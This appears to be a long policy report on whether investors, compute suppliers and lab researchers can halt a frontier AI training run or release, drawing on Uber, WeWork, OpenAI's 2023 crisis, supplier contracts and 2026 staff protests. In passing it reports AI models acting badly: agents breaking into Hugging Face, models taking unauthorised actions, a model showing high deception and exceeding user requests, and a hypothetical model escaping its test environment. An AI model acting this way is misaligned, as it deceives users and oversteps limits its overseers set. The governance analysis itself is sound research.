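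WeWork postponed the listing the following week, when it became clear that the company could not raise the $3 billion it needed for growth. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had put more than $10 billion into WeWork and led the effort to remove Neumann, according to Franklin, Sen and Koh (2019), in *WeWork's Neumann voted to oust himself as CEO after failed IPO*. Some directors began preparing for Neumann's departure over the weekend. On September 24 the seven-member board voted to remove him as chief executive, and Neumann voted for his own removal. He stayed on as chairman and agreed that his shares would carry three votes each after a listing.

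Without the listing, WeWork soon faced a "liquidity crisis", in the words of Chancellor Bouchard, who later heard a case about the rescue. JPMorgan offered up to $5 billion of debt. SoftBank made a rival offer and, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune (2019), proposed to pay Neumann $200 million to support its offer, give up much of his voting stake and leave the board.

WeWork, Neumann and SoftBank signed an agreement on October 22. SoftBank would provide about $5 billion in new debt and credit, bring forward $1.5 billion it had already promised, and buy up to $3 billion of other shareholders' stock. WeWork's announcement gave the price as $19.19 a share. SoftBank's stake would rise to about 80% from the 27.1% recorded by the Delaware Court of Chancery, but SoftBank did not get a majority of the votes. Neumann became a board observer, and the board took over voting his shares, according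 to CTech's *SoftBank Signs Agreement to Take Over WeWork* (2019).

SoftBank later abandoned the $3 billion share purchase, and a special committee of WeWork's board sued SoftBank over it (The We Company, *Verified Complaint*). Another founder in Neumann's position might demand payment before giving up any votes.

### Why the founders gave way

WeWork needed cash within months, and SoftBank was one of the few investors able to supply it. Uber's need was less urgent because it had raised more than $15 billion under Kalanick. But it planned to go public eventually, and would have struggled to do so while its largest investors were openly calling for a new chief executive. Both founders held most of their wealth in company shares, so refusing to leave could have cost them more than leaving.

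The scandals made it easier for investors to act together. Anyone could read about Greyball or Neumann's leases, so investors no longer had to persuade one another that something was wrong. Uber's five investors could also threaten publicity without revealing any secrets. Investors in an AI lab, however, might have only a test result that they have promised to keep confidential.

Both founders chose to yield, so these cases may make founders look easier to remove than they are. Florian noted that by 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Facebook through supervoting shares, had survived major public failures without a serious threat to his position. Facebook was already listed and very profitable, so it didn't need new money that investors could withhold.

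### Months of pressure and hours to release

| Stage | Uber | WeWork |
|---|---|---|
| First public alarm to the founder's departure | 121 days, from Fowler's post to the resignation | About six weeks, from the prospectus to the board vote |
| Final push by investors or directors | Several weeks of organising, then one day after the letter arrived | A few days |
| Departure to the loss of the founder's extra votes | About seven months | Four weeks, to the signing of the rescue |

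The investor revolts at Uber and WeWork began after a public alarm, and by then both companies had been behaving badly for years. Uber had used Greyball since at least 2014, and WeWork's investors had been funding its losses all along. A large training run can last for months, so a revolt as fast as WeWork's could in principle end before the run did. But outsiders have little to be alarmed about until the lab has tested the model, and by then much of the run may be over.

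A release leaves much less time. A lab can put a finished model on its servers or publish its weights within hours, so even the single day Kalanick took to consider the letter would be too long. Gurley needed weeks mainly because he had to assemble a group of investors from nothing. Investors could shorten the process by agreeing in advance on what would make them act and who would deliver the demand, but someone would still have to tell them about the release before it happened.

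### Would the same pressure work at an AI lab?

The founders of some AI labs are better protected than Kalanick or Neumann was. Kalanick needed the support of Camp and Graves to keep control, so investors could try to persuade them. On the reported terms, Mira Murati would need no allies at Thinking Machines Lab, and SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Elon Musk the way WeWork's board could dismiss Neumann.

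A bigger difference is access to money. A threat to stay out of a lab's next round has little force if other funds are eager to buy its shares. Investors also have to think about their other deals. Axios observed that the five firms at Uber had taken a big risk with their reputations, because founders choose whose money to accept and may avoid a firm known for removing chief executives. In AI, investors who rebel could be shut out of the most valuable investments of the decade.

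Some investors also think founder control benefits them. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) defend supervoting shares, arguing that they have let exceptional founders pursue long projects that ordinary shareholders might have cut short. SpaceX went public with Musk's control intact, which suggests that many buyers accept this argument, or at least the terms. WeWork, by contrast, had to cut Neumann's votes to try to win over the market.

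The fall in AI shares in late 2026 could give investors more power if it lasts. Labs spend heavily on computing, and one that cannot raise money on good terms may come to depend on a single rich backer, as WeWork did. But a private lab with cash would not be affected until its next funding round, and a lower share price does not reduce Musk's votes. Stronger investors would also not necessarily make a lab more careful, since backers who have lost money may want it to release its model early and start charging for it.

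Investors at Uber and WeWork were worried about conduct, legal risk and the value of their shares. The five Uber investors wrote that they believed in the company's mission, and none of their four demands was to stop a product or project. WeWork's new chief executives at first still planned to go public. The successor to an ousted lab founder could likewise let a dangerous training run continue, and might face more pressure than the founder to show results. The founder might also come back, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI in 2023.

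Investors worried about a particular model would do better to demand a delay than a resignation. A founder loses much less by postponing a release for a month than by giving up the company, so a weaker threat might be enough. But the investors would have to agree that the model was dangerous and accept a loss of revenue for the sake of safety. Investors at Uber and WeWork did not have to choose between safety and revenue, because they sought to remove the founders to protect their own money.

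## Can a cloud or chip supplier stop a customer's training run?

A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and most labs rent at least some of theirs. The company that owns the chips could halt a run within minutes, however many votes the founder holds. Investors at Uber and WeWork never had such direct control over daily operations. But a supplier may have promised not to use this power, and it usually doesn't know what its customer is training.

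### What a supplier could switch off

| How the lab gets its chips | What a supplier could physically do |
|---|---|
| Rents machines by the hour from a shared cloud | Close the account or refuse to provide more machines |
| Reserves a whole cluster, often for several years | Cut off the lab's access, the network or the power |
| Owns chips but keeps them in someone else's building | Cut the power or lock out the lab's staff |
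| Owns both the chips and the building | Withhold new chips, spare parts and software updates |

Labs generally do their largest training runs on reserved clusters or on machines they own. In September 2025 CoreWeave (2025), an AI cloud company, put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion. The newest contract, worth up to $6.5 billion, was for training OpenAI's most advanced models.

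A chip maker has much less control once it has delivered the chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, said in 2025 that its products have no kill switch. If it refused to sell a lab more chips, it could prevent a bigger run the following year but not stop one already under way.

### What the contracts allow

Labs and their suppliers rarely publish their contracts. CoreWeave, as a listed company, has filed some of its own, with parts blacked out. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, leaves the supplier very little freedom. CoreWeave may suspend the service only in these cases:

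- a court or law-enforcement order expressly requires it;
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand;
- the two companies have agreed on an outage, for instance for maintenance;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster, prevents it from providing the service;
- OpenAI has not paid an undisputed bill;
- OpenAI itself asks for the suspension.

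OpenAI must also follow CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of its machines. Most cloud contracts let the supplier cut off a customer that breaks such a policy, but in this one CoreWeave expressly gives up the right to terminate over a breach of the policy, or even over unlawful use. Its only remedy is an indemnity, OpenAI's promise to cover claims that others bring against CoreWeave.

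CoreWeave can still end the contract over other serious breaches, but it must first give OpenAI written notice and time to fix the breach. After termination, it generally has to keep the machines running for a transition period. The filed copy of the contract omits the length of both periods.

CoreWeave therefore has no grounds to stop a dangerous training run on its own initiative, even if the run breaks the law. A court or regulator could order CoreWeave to stop the service. If a court did so, CoreWeave would have to help OpenAI challenge the order if OpenAI asked.

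CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is looser. CoreWeave may suspend service at its sole discretion to protect the security of its own or its providers' networks and hardware, and a violation of the acceptable use policy counts as a breach. If a model escaped its test environment and began attacking CoreWeave's systems, CoreWeave could shut it off at once. The suspension clause would probably not cover an attack on an unrelated company, such as the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, and it does not cover the risk that a finished model might help someone build a weapon.

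Amazon's standard customer agreement gives the supplier more freedom to cut off a customer. Amazon can suspend an account immediately if its use poses a security risk to a third party or could expose anyone to liability, and it can close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice. A supplier might stretch "security risk" to cover training a model with strong hacking skills. But a lab that spends billions negotiates its own terms, and it will probably ask for terms like those in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave.

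### What a supplier can see

A supplier can estimate the size of a run without looking at the customer's data. The total computation is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the lab achieves, times the running time. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the lab achieves 40% of that, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. After about 29 days it passes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI.

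Network traffic can also help a supplier tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users. In the main stage of training, the chips exchange results in regular, synchronised bursts, whereas traffic from a model that serves users rises and falls with demand. The difference is less clear during reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for users.

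A supplier cannot tell from a cluster's behavior what the model can do, because the cluster behaves in much the same way whether the lab is training a better translator or a model that can hack into power stations. Evidence of danger would be in the lab's test results, which the supplier normally may not open. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave has no right to examine OpenAI's data. It may collect only statistics about its own service, such as uptime and capacity use, and these must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information.

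CoreWeave must also keep what it observes confidential unless the law requires disclosure, so a voluntary warning to a regulator could break the contract. Suppliers sometimes take their concerns to the government anyway, as Amazon did in June 2026.

### Proposals to make suppliers check their customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed rules for cloud companies modelled on banks' identity checks. Above a set amount of computing power, a cloud company would verify who the customer was, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), in which suppliers would also help verify what customers report about large runs and could enforce the rules by cutting off access.

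In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask about a customer's plans and to be able to shut down its training promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. No American law appears to require a cloud company to report a domestic lab's training run.

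Such rules would help most with unknown customers. It is already public who runs Thinking Machines Lab and xAI, so an identity check adds nothing for them. A regulator would still learn from a report of a large run when it started and how big it was, which could prompt questions. A founder could stay below the reporting threshold at each supplier by dividing the run among several, but splitting a run across distant sites makes it slower and harder to manage.

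### Parler and an Israeli military unit

Cloud companies have cut off customers for causing harm. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its hosting the following night. Amazon said Parler had breached its hosting terms by repeatedly failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued for breach of contract and accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, a Parler competitor. On January 21 a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because Parler was unlikely to win on either claim. Parler came back with another host on February 15, after about five weeks offline.

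Microsoft acted more slowly against a larger customer. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, after reviewing its own business records, the company disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the data elsewhere.

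These cases show that a supplier can act within a day when its contract allows it, and that a court may let the decision stand. But outsiders provided the evidence both times, since anyone could read the posts on Parler and journalists uncovered the phone recordings. Both customers were also causing harm that Amazon and Microsoft could say broke an existing rule. A training run has no victims yet, and the evidence that it might be dangerous stays inside the lab. Also, neither customer provided a large share of its supplier's revenue.

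### Safe Superintelligence's two suppliers

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. In April 2025 the lab was using TPUs, chips that Google designs and rents out, for its research, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence to use Google's TPU chips for research* (2025). The same week, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported that Google's parent company and Nvidia had invested in SSI. Google was now SSI's supplier and part-owner, as well as a competitor that trains its own models. If Google had cut SSI off and cited safety, many people would have suspected another motive.

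On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a further investment in SSI and access to its new Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI promised a tenfold increase within 12 months and said its research was now "worth scaling". If Google supplied all of SSI's chips before the deal and Nvidia supplies all the added computing power, Google's share of the total will fall to about a tenth, and Google could then do little to stop SSI's largest runs.

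Nvidia's power over SSI will grow over the same period. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment. Bloomberg valued the deal at several billion dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put Nvidia's stake at about $5 billion. SSI has no revenue, so it would struggle to pay for a cluster of this size without its investors. If Nvidia delivers the machines in stages, it could in principle attach a safety condition to each delivery. Nvidia will have less leverage once SSI has the machines, particularly if SSI owns them rather than rents them, which is unclear from the announcement.

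Nvidia also knows more about SSI's work than a supplier normally would, because it invested after getting what it called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. A supplier with that access could ask what the research might lead to and refuse to supply chips if the answer was frightening. But Nvidia was deciding whether to invest, and the announcement mentions no safety condition. It also mentions no right to inspect the research again, though the most dangerous findings may come only after SSI has scaled up.

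The deal gives Nvidia good reasons to want SSI to train more. As a shareholder, Nvidia will gain if the research succeeds, and Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors. Globes also reports that some of SSI's backers are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

Thinking Machines Lab is in a similar position. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported in March that, alongside the compute deal, Nvidia and the lab would work together to adapt the lab's products to Nvidia's chips. The better that work goes, the harder it will be for Thinking Machines to use another supplier's chips.

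### xAI as its own landlord

xAI, by contrast, trains on machines that its parent company owns. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, stated in May 2026 that Grok 5 was training at Colossus II, a SpaceX data centre. No cloud company can suspend that run. Nvidia could refuse to sell SpaceX more chips, and the local utility could refuse to supply more electricity, although xAI has generated some of its own with gas turbines. Elon Musk controls both the lab and its landlord, so a supplier's refusal would mainly limit how fast xAI could grow.

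SpaceX also has power over one of xAI's competitors. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This is the closest any supplier has come to publicly claiming a safety veto over a lab. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contains such a right. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

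SpaceX may not need the clause, because it can eventually take back the machines without giving a reason under both reported versions of its deal with Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same terms. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

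The threat would not have stopped a training run at Colossus 1, at least at first. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that Anthropic was using the site to run finished models for its customers. Losing the site would have slowed Anthropic's service and reduced its sales. A competitor could use that commercial leverage for reasons unrelated to safety. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than the person in charge of it, because Musk "can change his mind."

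### What refusing would cost the supplier

CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for reserved capacity even if they don't use it. At the end of 2024 it had $15.1 billion in contracted future revenue, and its first OpenAI contract, signed in March 2025, could add about three quarters of that amount. Suspending such a customer would endanger a large part of CoreWeave's future income, which the lenders who financed its chips also depend on.

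CoreWeave could also face a large claim for damages. Its contract with OpenAI caps most claims and excludes lost revenue, but these limits do not apply to wilful misconduct. If CoreWeave deliberately switched off a run without a permitted reason, OpenAI could argue that the limits did not apply. New York law governs the contract, and the state's highest court has read a similar exception narrowly, so OpenAI might lose that argument, but few suppliers would want to take the risk. Letting the run continue is financially safer, because OpenAI has promised to cover claims arising from its own unlawful use of the machines.

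Suppliers also depend on the labs they supply. Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Of this, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). An amended filing a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045. Of that total, $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

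A supplier with a share of those commitments has a strong reason to keep Anthropic running. Anthropic needs to earn a great deal from the capacity it has promised to pay for, and it loses money whenever its chips stand idle. Long contracts can therefore make a lab less willing to pause a run.

If one supplier refuses, a lab can look for another. Suppliers could prevent this by refusing together, but under competition law, an agreement among competitors not to serve a customer can be an illegal boycott, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A supplier that acts alone runs less legal risk, unless it dominates its market, as Nvidia might, or competes with the lab it turns away, as Google and SpaceX might. A government order to all suppliers would avoid the legal risk of a joint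 refusal.

### How long a lab would need to move

A lab that loses its cluster can resume the training run on another one from a checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the model and anything else needed to continue training. For a model with 2 trillion weights, a checkpoint takes up about 30 terabytes at 15 bytes per weight. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy it in about 40 minutes. But the lab could still lose weeks of work if it stored its checkpoints only with one supplier and that supplier suddenly cut it off.

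Finding enough free chips takes much longer than copying the files. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that SpaceX would provide all of Colossus 1 within a month of the deal, but the data centre already existed and xAI had moved its training elsewhere. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months. These examples suggest rough estimates for a well-funded lab:

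| What the lab has to do | Likely delay to a large run |
|---|---|
| Restart on similar chips that it already rents elsewhere | Days to two weeks |
| Rent a finished cluster with similar chips | One to three months |
| Switch to another maker's chips and adapt its software | Three to six months |
| Wait for a new data centre | A year or more |

Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* describes a strategy of using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which makes the shorter delays more likely if one supplier drops out. But PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that an emergency move from Colossus would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which helped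 turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

The notice period could matter more than any of these delays. With 90 days' notice, a lab could finish many training runs before it had to leave and use the time to find another cluster. A supplier that wanted to stop a run would need the right to suspend service immediately, which CoreWeave lacks under its contract with OpenAI.

Cutting off computing would do even less to stop a release. A finished model can run on far fewer chips than the lab needed to train it, and if the lab publishes the weights, other people will run the model on their own chips. SSI could probably move small experiments between Google's chips and Nvidia's fairly quickly, because it will have worked with both. A run that filled SSI's entire new Nvidia cluster would be much harder to move, since few suppliers have that many idle chips.

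## Can researchers stop a decision by refusing or leaving?

A lab's researchers know far more than a chip supplier about what a training run might produce. They write the code, see the test results first and can stop work the same day. But they have no formal veto. Most American employees can quit whenever they like, and their employers can usually dismiss them just as freely, so a researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model may lose the job. Researchers do have leverage, but how much depends on how badly the lab needs them.

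### Why labs depend on their staff

Very few people can build the most advanced models. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist recalls a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how. The number had grown by then, but standout researchers still earned $5 million a year or more. California, where many labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so a rival can hire an unhappy researcher immediately.

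Researchers have the most leverage in a small team, where one person may be the only one who understands part of the system. They also gain leverage before a funding round, because investors in a young lab are largely paying for its people.

A walkout during a training run could also do damage, but the run might continue for weeks until something serious broke. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

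Staff have the least leverage at release, because a handful of engineers can put a finished model online and one person can publish its weights. The Brookings commentary accepts that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and notes that a lab's leaders control the budget. If labs automate more of their research, they will also need fewer people to agree.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed how much leverage they could have when the board dismissed Sam Altman. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business, and no investor had a seat. Its six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

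On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave staff almost no details. Toner said the following year that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

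Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the dismissal only just before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

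On Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The number soon passed 700. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

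Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman stayed off the board at first and agreed to an investigation. In March 2024 the law firm that ran it concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. The share sale went ahead.

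The OpenAI staff's threat to leave restored Altman as chief executive and defeated the board. Nine in ten employees joined the demand, and they had little to lose by leaving because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman's return also protected the value of their shares. Researchers who refused to train a dangerous model would be opposing their chief executive, probably without most of their colleagues, and would put their own shares at risk. A popular founder could also use a similar staff threat against a safety committee.

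### Departures from Thinking Machines Lab and xAI

Murati faced a walkout at her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, in January 2026. She told an all-hands meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, for poor performance and talking to competitors, according to The Information's account as relayed in The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Two researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned over Slack during the meeting. OpenAI soon announced that it had hired all three. Two more people left the next day, one of them for OpenAI. The lab had now lost three of its six co-founders, including one who had gone to Meta the previous autumn.

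The departures came while Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, more than five times that of its previous round, and they "rattled" some of its investors. But Murati soon named a new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, and in March the lab announced its large computing deal with Nvidia. There is no public sign that she gave up any voting power. She may even have gained some, if the departing founders' 100-vote shares became ordinary shares when the founders left or sold them.

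xAI lost more of its founders. Elon Musk started the company in 2023 with 11 others. Six of them had left by mid-February 2026, including Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who announced their exits about a week after SpaceX took over the company. The last of the 11 reportedly left in March, the month in which Musk wrote that he was rebuilding xAI from the foundations. By May, xAI was training Grok 5, and in June SpaceX sold shares to the public with Musk's control intact.

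These departures show that a founder can lose half or all of the founding team and still keep control, raise money and start the next run. But none of the people who left either lab is known to have demanded that it stop a particular model. Igor Babuschkin, who left xAI in August 2025, said he would fund AI safety research, but he praised the company when he left. The departures therefore don't show what would happen if researchers left to stop a particular model.

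### The protests of 2026

Safety became a common reason for staff protest in the summer of 2026. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI development (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*). By early August, 1,324 people had signed, including Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). Employees of xAI and Thinking Machines also signed (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026).

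The signers asked governments to act and did not threaten to stop work, so they put little pressure on their employers, some of whom agreed with them. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and he had discussed similar tools with the White House. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view in the industry that development might need to slow down but that no lab could do so alone.

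The petition may still have had some effect. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing alarm among researchers, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, which gave them reason enough to pause. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month after the petition appeared.

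On September 7, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. He urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions". The post reached more than 115 million views within days. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with some of it but stayed at the company. Coxon was not objecting to a particular decision. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that competition would make it cut corners later.

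David Robinson had been closer to release decisions. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he said he had resigned because OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

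### Has a resignation delayed a release?

No public evidence shows that a resignation has delayed the release of a frontier model. The case most easily mistaken for one is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked.

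OpenAI's announcement came three weeks after Coxon left a different company and five days before Robinson's essay. The public attention and Robinson's departure might have made OpenAI more cautious, but the company attributed its decision to the model's behaviour. If that is right, employees who had stayed to test the model helped to stop the release.

Google's Dragonfly project, a censored search engine for China, is a better precedent, although it did not involve a frontier model. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company through supervoting shares. After reporters revealed the project in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and several resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. Google never launched the search engine, and told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

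The resignations at Google were only part of the pressure over Dragonfly. Members of Congress and human rights groups also attacked the project, and Google's privacy staff objected to how the engineers were using search data. The protesters had months to organise because news of the project leaked well before it was ready to launch. Researchers who object to an AI model might have only days between an alarming test result and the release.

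### Should researchers who object leave?

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called on safety-minded staff to quit frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work at the labs is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. He has an interest in the outcome, since he invites researchers to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit lab he founded.

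The main argument against Bengio's advice is that leaving removes the people most likely to object. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. The team had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers fear that "less conscientious people" would replace them if they stopped. He left anyway, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

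The disagreement depends on how easily a lab can replace the people who leave. If the lab can't replace them, it has to slow down. If it hires equally careful people, it loses little more than time, but if the replacements care less about safety, it may release dangerous models more readily. Safety staff probably have less leverage than the engineers who run training, because a lab can keep training without its safety staff. A resignation would put more pressure on the lab if those engineers joined in, or if the person leaving gave a regulator specific evidence about a model.

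Staying does not guarantee influence either. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" in how the three had handled research information, and that OpenAI insisted it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers deny wrongdoing. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing, and that senior people knew of Balesni's work with outsiders and supported it.

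No outside review has settled who is right about why the three were fired. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, any of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July petition might hesitate to object to a particular model's release in the future.

### Shares, silence and visas

A researcher who leaves can lose a great deal of money. Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, which employees earn gradually by staying. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Even vested shares in a private lab are hard to sell, and the lab usually decides which employees can sell and when.

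Some labs have used employees' equity to discourage criticism. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

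Foreign researchers who quit may also lose their right to stay in the United States. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change visa status or leave the country. A top researcher could probably find a sponsor at a rival lab in that time, but leaving the industry in protest would be harder.

### What SB 53 protects

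California's SB 53 partly fills the gap that Kokotajlo and the others complained about. Since January 2026 it has protected some employees who report a danger even if the lab has broken no law. It gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have narrower protection, mainly under California's general whistleblower law.

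| | Covered employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A violation of SB 53, or a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger | A violation of SB 53 |
| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A government agency, a manager, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
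| What they need to believe | They have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the danger or violation | They have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation |

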